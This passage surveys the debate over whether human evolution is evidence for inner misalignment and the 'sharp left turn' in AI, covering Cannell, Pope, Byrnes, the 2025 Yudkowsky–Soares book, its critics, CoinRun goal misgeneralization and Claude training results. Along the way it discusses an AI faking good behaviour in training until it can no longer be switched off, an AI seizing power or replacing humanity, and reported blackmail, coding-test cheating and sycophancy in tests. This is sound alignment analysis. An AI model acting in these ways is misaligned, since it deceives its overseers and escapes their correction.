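Cannell is right that a forecast is not an observation, but TekhneMakre replied that people's stated and felt intentions are historical evidence about what they intend. A commenter on Cannell's post argued that if tools for reading an AI's internal workings showed that it was plotting to kill you, that would be strong evidence even while you were still alive. Cannell accepted that observed mental states would count, so the plans of people who say they would give up their biological bodies should probably count too. He gave a better reply to another commenter, saying that opinions from around 1900 would have been little use for predicting 2023. These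 plans therefore tell us something about what people want now, which is all that selection-misalignment requires, and much less about what will happen to human DNA.

Cannell bases his own forecast for AI on an analogy between whole systems. Evolution produced brains, and the competition of ideas in technology is producing AI in a similar way, so he expects similar success. The forecast depends on having many AIs, because a large population averages out the deviations of its members. He says the analogy would break down if a single AI suddenly took over the world, which he compares to one medieval person seizing the world by magic. He gave a 50% to 90% chance that such a person's world would still score reasonably well on IGF, and agreed that those odds would still mean a high risk of doom. The averaging also requires the AIs to have different faults, so it wouldn't work with a million copies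 of one system.

### Selection for existence

The AI researcher Katja Grace also thinks humanity may be doing well by evolution's standard, but she defines that standard more broadly. Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) grants that people don't spread their genes spectacularly well. If they cared about that, families would now have fifty children. But she argues that natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist. That includes organisms that survive and reproduce, ideas that stay in people's minds, tools that are easy to copy, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains.

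By this standard humanity could do astonishingly well, since it might spread to other galaxies and last for a very long time. Grace finds this surprising because we might have expected the urges behind it, which worked in 200,000 BC, to stop working in conditions so different from those they evolved in. She also thinks humanity has a large chance of wrecking its prospects. A commenter noted a precedent for the view in philosophy of biology, Frédéric Bouchard's 2004 doctoral thesis, which connects fitness with persistence.

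Gwern answered that this amounted to group selection, the idea that traits spread because they benefit the group. Gwern pointed out that selection will favour individuals who are driving their group to extinction, as long as their share of the remaining population grows. Variant A is an example. Grace may still be right that humanity will last a long time, but if selection didn't shape human motives to make humanity last, then its survival would not be an example of humans doing what selection shaped them to do.

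A second reply explains more of what surprised her. Surviving and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so capable agents with many different goals would try to survive and spread through the galaxy. Humans would probably do this whether or not their goals matched anything selection had favoured. The commenter would be much more optimistic about AI if developers only wanted it to do something that nearly any AI would do anyway. An AI that replaced humanity and filled the galaxy would also score very well on existence. The standard may even be too broad for anything to fail it, since the universe will probably end in a cold, uniform state that will be extremely persistent.

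### Fitness as a measure of selection

Cannell and Grace each name something that evolution selected for and argue that humans do well on it. Kaj Sotala argued in 2023 that evolution did not select for any single thing. In his view, selection favours particular traits in particular environments, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

He works through the example of someone breeding moths for a light colour. There are 100 moths and two variants of a colour gene. Thirty-six moths carry two light variants, 48 carry one of each, and 16 carry two dark ones. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each of these moths passes on 100 gene copies, the result is:

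| Variant | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness (after ÷ before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The light variant rises from 60% of the total to 67.5%. Sotala says it would be strange to describe the breeder as optimizing for fitness. The breeder wanted light moths. Whatever variant a breeder selects has the highest fitness by definition, so the fitness figures measure how much advantage the breeder's choice gave the light variant.

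In nature the favoured trait also keeps changing. Most peppered moths in England were pale until soot darkened the cities and gave dark moths the advantage. When the air became cleaner, pale moths became common again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. If some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, trees take over. The trees produce less fruit than the bushes did because they use so much energy to make wood.

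Sotala concludes that humans mostly still want what selection made them want. They want to have sex, have children and look after them, along with many other things that have always competed with these. He doubts that contraception broke an old link between sex and surviving offspring, because people could always limit their families by infanticide or neglect. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. An AI trained steadily toward one target might therefore keep to it even better than humans have kept to their mixture of drives.

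The AI researcher Leo Gao accepted most of these facts but thought the argument still held. The moth breeder chooses a colour first, and that choice determines which moths are fit. In a sooty city nobody chooses a colour, and dark moths spread because they survive and reproduce better. Survival and reproduction are therefore a better description of what selection favours than any list of colours. The argument also doesn't require humans to have acquired new drives. An AI that wanted something else all along might please people during training because they could switch it off. Once they no longer could, the same drive would produce very different behaviour.

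Sotala then separated two claims similar to the weak and strong forms described earlier. He accepted the weak claim, because drives persist when their consequences change, but denied that the human record supports the strong one.

Gao replied that the argument needs only the weak claim, because abstract drives can lead to entirely new actions. The eradication of smallpox, for example, came from old motives like altruism and the fear of death. Sotala thought ancient people would have understood the project and cheered for the doctors. If an AI's drives carried over to new situations in the same way, we would probably be happy with the result.

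But the ancients would have cheered because they shared the motive, whereas in Gao's example the AI has a motive its makers never knew about. Sotala's moth example weakens the idea that selection had one fixed target that humans then abandoned, but it doesn't show which drives an AI will pick up in training.

### Whether fitness has to involve DNA

Suppose people one day upload their minds to computers and leave no DNA behind. Cannell thinks this could still count as success, because what matters is the information in DNA. A civilization that simulated its ancestors in detail might preserve and greatly multiply that information.

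Alex Turner, commenting on Soares's October essay, argued that the past can't settle what evolution selected for. Until now, genes have always been written in DNA, so the history of selection fits "fitness for genomes only" and "fitness for the relevant information in any form" equally well. Turner added that many objectives people might train an AI on have the same problem.

Byrnes made the argument at more length under Cannell's post. He treats evolution as a learning process that rewards some outcomes, and points out that its history is exactly what we would see if it rewarded any of these:

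- gene copies in literal DNA molecules in the physical world;
- gene copies in DNA molecules, either physical or accurately simulated;
- gene copies in any format that works the way DNA does.

The list could be extended indefinitely, and a comment under Grace's post adds the existence and spread of things in general. If everyone uploads their minds, the future scores zero on the first reward but might score extremely well on the third. Looking for the truest description of natural selection won't help us choose among these rewards. Byrnes says we should ask which description is closest to what AI developers will do, and he thinks none is close enough to teach us much.

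He also broke the dispute into separate claims about a learning process that rewards X:

1. The trained mind will not necessarily want X explicitly.
2. The trained mind cannot possibly want X explicitly.
3. If nobody makes a particular effort at alignment, the trained mind will, with some probability, catastrophically fail to achieve X at all.
4. If the trained mind wants Y, which is closely related to X, it will still end up producing a lot of X.

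Byrnes thinks the first claim is true and that evolution is an example of it. Cannell mostly agrees with the claim but thinks evolution is, if anything, a counterexample, because an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of their children and kin was pursuing fitness as explicitly as anyone could before biologists had the concept. Byrnes thinks the second claim is false, since someone almost certainly understands inclusive genetic fitness and wants to maximize it.

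On the third claim, Byrnes guessed that Soares would put the probability at about 90%. Byrnes himself put it at perhaps 50% for the kind of AI he expects, and wouldn't give a figure for learning processes in general. He agreed with Cannell that humans today are doing much better than catastrophic failure, but didn't take this as useful evidence about AI.

Cannell's optimism requires the fourth claim. Humans have wanted things related to fitness and have produced many copies of their genes. Cannell conceded that the claim depends on the details, and said he meant only that alignment has not been a problem for evolution so far. Byrnes can imagine pairs of X and Y for which the claim holds, but thinks it often fails spectacularly. The more an AI can invent new technology and reshape itself and the world, the more easily it can reach situations in which X and Y diverge.

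## Whether evolution is a good model of AI training

Shard theorists accept that humans don't maximize fitness, but they argue that evolution and AI training work so differently that the human case provides very little evidence about AI. The AI researcher Quintin Pope gave a short version of this objection in a comment on Soares's essay, and later critics have made similar arguments.

### Genomes, brains and parameters

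Natural selection affects people's values only indirectly. It changes which genes are common, and genes influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The brain then forms values over a lifetime of experience. Alex Flint, replying to Pope, summarized this as a chain from blueprint to agent to behaviour. Selection works on the blueprint, whereas the usual method of training an AI works on the agent.

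That method is gradient descent. A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters, written θ. Developers choose a measure of error, the loss *L*(θ), and a computer repeats the step

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ),

where ∇*L*(θ) gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased, and η sets the size of the step. Every parameter gets its own correction.

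The human genome is far too small to list the brain connections that make up an adult's values, though it can give rules for growing and adjusting connections. It has about 3 billion bases, each one of four letters, so each base holds 2 bits and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. Pakkenberg and colleagues (2003) estimated in *Aging and the human neocortex* that the neocortex alone has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections through which brain cells signal to each other. Even if the genome did nothing except wire the neocortex, it would have only one bit for every 25,000 synapses.

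Pope also points out that a person can't value IGF itself without having the concept, which ancestral humans never had. A gene variant that would have made people devoted to IGF once they learned about it therefore gave its carriers no advantage. Pope thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if drives that selection had tuned to other things also produced that devotion. He compares it to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only shape the fuselage before takeoff and don't know where the airport is. An AI, however, will presumably have a concept of human values while developers are still training it.

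James Payor thought the comparison with evolution still held, because gradient descent has no separate module of values to work on. It makes whatever small changes improve the results, and Payor expected these to build up into a mess that further training doesn't clean up. Payor offered as possible evidence that it seems hard to retrain a language model to fill a gap in the middle of a text, but easy to teach the same skill from the start of training. Payor also doubted that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to work with, since they could think about the multitude of their descendants or the power of their family.

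Pope answered that the important feature is the two-level structure, in which evolution adjusts a learning process that then makes its own adjustments. The ancestral ideas that Payor listed are related to IGF but distinct from it, and people tend to value them more than IGF, as Pope's account would predict. Fitness is also a poor reward signal, because differences in it usually appear too late to influence what a brain learns. Pope concluded that humans would have been indifferent to IGF even if inner misalignment never occurred in AI, so their indifference is almost no evidence about whether it will.

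This explains the human case well, but it doesn't fully answer Payor. When fruit and roots are the only foods available, an agent that seeks sweetness and one that seeks calories score equally well, so the loss doesn't favor either, however many parameters gradient descent can adjust. Which one training produces has to depend on something else, such as which is easier to reach from the network's starting point. Having a concept of human values doesn't settle it either, because an AI could use the concept to predict what people want without wanting the same things.

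Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, goes further than Payor. He argues that, with a handful of assumptions, evolution in the limit *is* gradient descent, because the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. Computing the gradient directly is a vastly more efficient way to find the same update. This similarity in how the two processes choose a direction doesn't address Pope's objection, which is about what they change.

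### The leap in human abilities

Pope extended the objection to Soares's "sharp left turn" in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Human abilities grew suddenly by evolutionary standards, and Pope attributes this to culture. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass on part of what they had learned, knowledge began to accumulate through learning, which is much faster than genetic evolution.

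He estimates the difference in speed. If a brain makes two learning updates a second for a 20-year generation, it makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates,

while selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The calculation treats one brain update as worth one generation of selection, which is hard to check, though Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably worth more. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still leave culture far ahead.

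Pope sees no comparable reserve of wasted learning in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model, rather than into billions of steps of learning that they delete before making one small change to the design. He accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, either because AIs do AI research or because they gather their own training data. But he expects improvement by these routes to be less abrupt than it was for humans, and developers can study both in existing systems.

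Pope thinks we should infer little from evolution, and he illustrates this with an imaginary carmaker called EVO-Inc. whose cars sometimes explode. The company is run by insane space clowns who fit armed landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers learn nothing from the explosions about whether their own cars will explode.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that if a major company really had dominated the market while using landmines as hubcaps, that would be worth knowing before trusting other companies to avoid obvious dangers. He also asked readers to imagine that civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, and that humans consciously pursued their genetic fitness. We would surely be less worried about AI in that case, he argued, so what actually happened must count as some evidence.

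Pope responded with probabilities. Suppose we want to know whether there are general causes that make optimized systems leap ahead suddenly. The human leap multiplies the odds that such causes exist by

*P*(leap | general causes) / *P*(leap | no general causes).

Soares's argument requires the top number to be near 1 and the bottom number to be near 0. Pope thinks culture alone would have produced the leap, so in his view both numbers are near 1 and the odds hardly change. He considered Mowshowitz's imaginary history close to impossible and said it would contradict nearly all his models of how abilities develop.

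How much evidence remains depends on how sure we are of the cultural explanation. Someone who gave culture only a 50% chance of producing the leap without general causes would get a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is modest evidence and well short of what a confident prediction needs.

Pope also denies that humans are an example of a system trained in one environment and then used in another. Brains keep learning throughout life, so he counts ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs on different data. Mowshowitz replied that this is hardly comforting, because if a system's values depend so heavily on the details of its training, developers who keep changing their data and methods may keep getting different values. Pope was baffled by this and asked where else a system's values could come from.

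Pope's distinction has some merit, but new options can also change behaviour within one lifetime. Many women who first took the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up without it and didn't need a new upbringing to see its use.

### Learning within a lifetime

Pope thinks AI training is better compared to a person's learning over a lifetime, and Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, agrees. In Byrnes's version, the genome corresponds to the code that developers write, including the rewards, and a human lifetime corresponds to a training run. His January 2025 review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, uses this comparison to defend something close to Soares's conclusion.

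Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer, "Ev", who has intentions and builds early humans with innate drives and an ability to learn. At first they do roughly what Ev intended. Then they keep learning and inventing for thousands of years without further supervision, and they turn out in ways that would surprise Ev. New technology, such as contraception, lets them satisfy their drives without producing the results Ev wanted from those drives.

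Developers could end up in Ev's position if they write a reward function, watch a system behave well, and then let it learn and invent on its own. Ev's difficulty doesn't come from having to work through a genome, so Pope's two-level explanation doesn't remove it. The story applies most directly to AIs that go on learning after their developers stop checking them closely. But developers can keep checking, test a system in more situations than Ev did, and look inside it.

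The same comparison can support a more hopeful view. Alex Turner, commenting on Soares's essay, pointed out that humans acquire human values, so at least one kind of learning system can do so fairly easily. Byrnes and Turner use the comparison to address different questions. Ev wants to know whether learners will do what their designer intended in situations the designer never foresaw. Turner's observation is about whether human values are especially hard to learn, and it provides little evidence about whether an AI with a different design would learn them.

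### The argument returns in 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which brought the argument from evolution to a general audience. The economist Robin Hanson paraphrased the book's case in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. On his reading, even if we know how selection or training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want outside those conditions. Hardly anyone could have predicted ice cream, sucralose or the peacock's tail, the argument goes, and we are no better placed to predict what a much more powerful AI will want.

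In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection works through a small genome while gradient descent adjusts every parameter. They argue that this makes humanlike values *less* likely in an AI. Our ancestors benefited from looking like honest friends. A genome has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection took the simpler route of producing people who really did care about honesty and friendship. Gradient descent doesn't need that shortcut, because it can give an AI huge numbers of conversational patterns. An AI can also learn to predict what a friendly person would say without becoming friendly, much as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

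A companion page, *Human Values Are Contingent*, adds that raising an AI like a child wouldn't reliably help, because culture shaped human values by interacting with a particular kind of brain. It also suggests that even human moral progress may have depended on historical accidents, and traces the end of most slavery partly to Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people equal.

This is a reasonable objection to the expectation that kindness will appear automatically. It also makes evolution harder to use as a forecast, because if small differences between processes lead to very different values, we can't infer how large the gap will be in an AI from the gap between human drives and fitness. The precision that lets gradient descent store patterns of lying would also let developers train those patterns away, at least where they can detect them.

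The philosopher Will MacAskill objected to the book's use of evolution on other grounds. He argued that developers are trying to produce AIs that behave well in new situations, whereas evolution had no goal of producing creatures that would maximize fitness in new environments. Developers can test an AI in a wide range of conditions, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can also shape individual minds during training, examine them with interpretability tools, and train against a general desire for power. MacAskill thought evolution was fine for giving a layperson the gist of training, but a bad guide to how hard alignment is.

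Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had misread the argument. He said the book uses evolution only to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated, even in a single training run. In his view, the pessimistic conclusion also depends on further premises, namely that some complications are hard to spot or fix, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or after AIs have built new AIs. MacAskill's list describes what developers can do across the whole project, so Gillen thought it didn't address the claim about a single run.

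One commenter thought few readers would find such a precise argument in a popular book, and that the book should have said more about what happens when developers look at results and adjust. Gillen's version is better than the one MacAskill attacked, but it depends mostly on the added premises, and evolution provides little support for those. Whether developers can find and repair a flaw before it matters depends on their tools.

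The AI researcher Paul Christiano had suggested animal breeding as a closer comparison, since breeders choose what to select for. He thought that people bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour, and that with careful, friendly breeders the process might break down only far beyond present human abilities. Another commenter on Gillen's reply objected that breeding leaves out a later change in circumstances, when an AI might go from having few options to being able to seize power. The commenter argued that nobody can realistically test how an AI would behave then, just as a person told they had become emperor of the galaxy wouldn't believe it.

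In November 2025, three co-founders of the AI company Mechanize replied to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025). They repeat Pope's point about the genome and compare evolution to training an algorithm that itself trains a network. They argue that quirks in the final network are unsurprising but give little evidence about training a network directly. In their view, you *do* get what you train for. As an example of direct training, they say that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

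The example is a bit too convenient, because upbringing may predict what people say about lending much better than what they do when they have the chance to make a profitable loan. The dispute over AI is largely about this difference between what is said and what is done. The supplement's point about brains also applies, because a child starts out with human drives.

Barnett and colleagues make a stronger complaint about evidence, that the book's chapter on misalignment contains almost no research on real AI systems. The supplement does list blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, among other cases, as signs of "alien drives", but they answer that all of these behaviours are recognizably human. That may be true, but it doesn't make them harmless, and developers hadn't asked for blackmail. The cases are much better evidence that training can produce unwanted behaviour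 than that an AI's motives will be alien.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 post, argues that broad analogies may have been useful for thinking about AI in 2005, but researchers can now study how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations. By comparison, it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the war in Ukraine from the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million, because even poor direct evidence about that war is far more informative.

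The post accepts the weak form of the argument from evolution and rejects much stronger versions. It adds that evolution's failure to write an abstract goal into a genome suggests only that developers couldn't instil one by choosing a network's architecture and general training settings, which nobody is trying to do. A commenter replied that the argument never needed evolution, which is just one example of a more general point. In the commenter's view, a low loss shows that a system did well in training, but not how it did so, and therefore not how it will act elsewhere.

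### How trained systems generalize

An early experiment showed this happening in a simple AI. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully. Its abilities carried over to the new levels, but it appeared to have learned the wrong goal.

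The CoinRun experiment supports the weak form without relying on the analogy to evolution. Gradient descent adjusted the agent directly, so this kind of failure doesn't require a genome and a separate lifetime of learning. But the failure became much less common when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. This is some evidence against the strong form, at least where developers know which features of training to vary. The researchers knew exactly what the agent might confuse with the coin, but developers of a general-purpose AI often won't know what it might confuse with its intended goal.

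Recent experiments on language models give more mixed evidence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) studied older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas. Giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation, so the good behaviour spread well beyond the training examples. It also helped to train on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

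Training directly on cases like the test worked less well, improving scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. This is another example of the weak form, since selecting for good results on one kind of problem didn't make the model behave better in general. But the advice training succeeded with the same kind of model, so gradient descent doesn't inevitably lead to poor generalization. Contrary to the strong form, how far good behaviour carries over seems to depend a lot on what developers train on.

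These results don't show that the problem is under control. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team says that alignment training often fails to carry over well to new situations, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His judgement is broader than a result from one set of tests, and it makes the success of the advice training look less typical.

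Even so, training that changes behaviour only in narrow contexts is different from training that produces a hidden goal opposed to the developers' aims. Outside those contexts, a model may behave as it did before, which could be good or bad. Lindsey's observation supports the weak form and counts against assuming that good test results will hold everywhere, but it is only limited evidence for catastrophe. If good behaviour before the sharp left turn should reassure us very little, as Soares holds, then failures in today's models also do little to confirm his prediction.
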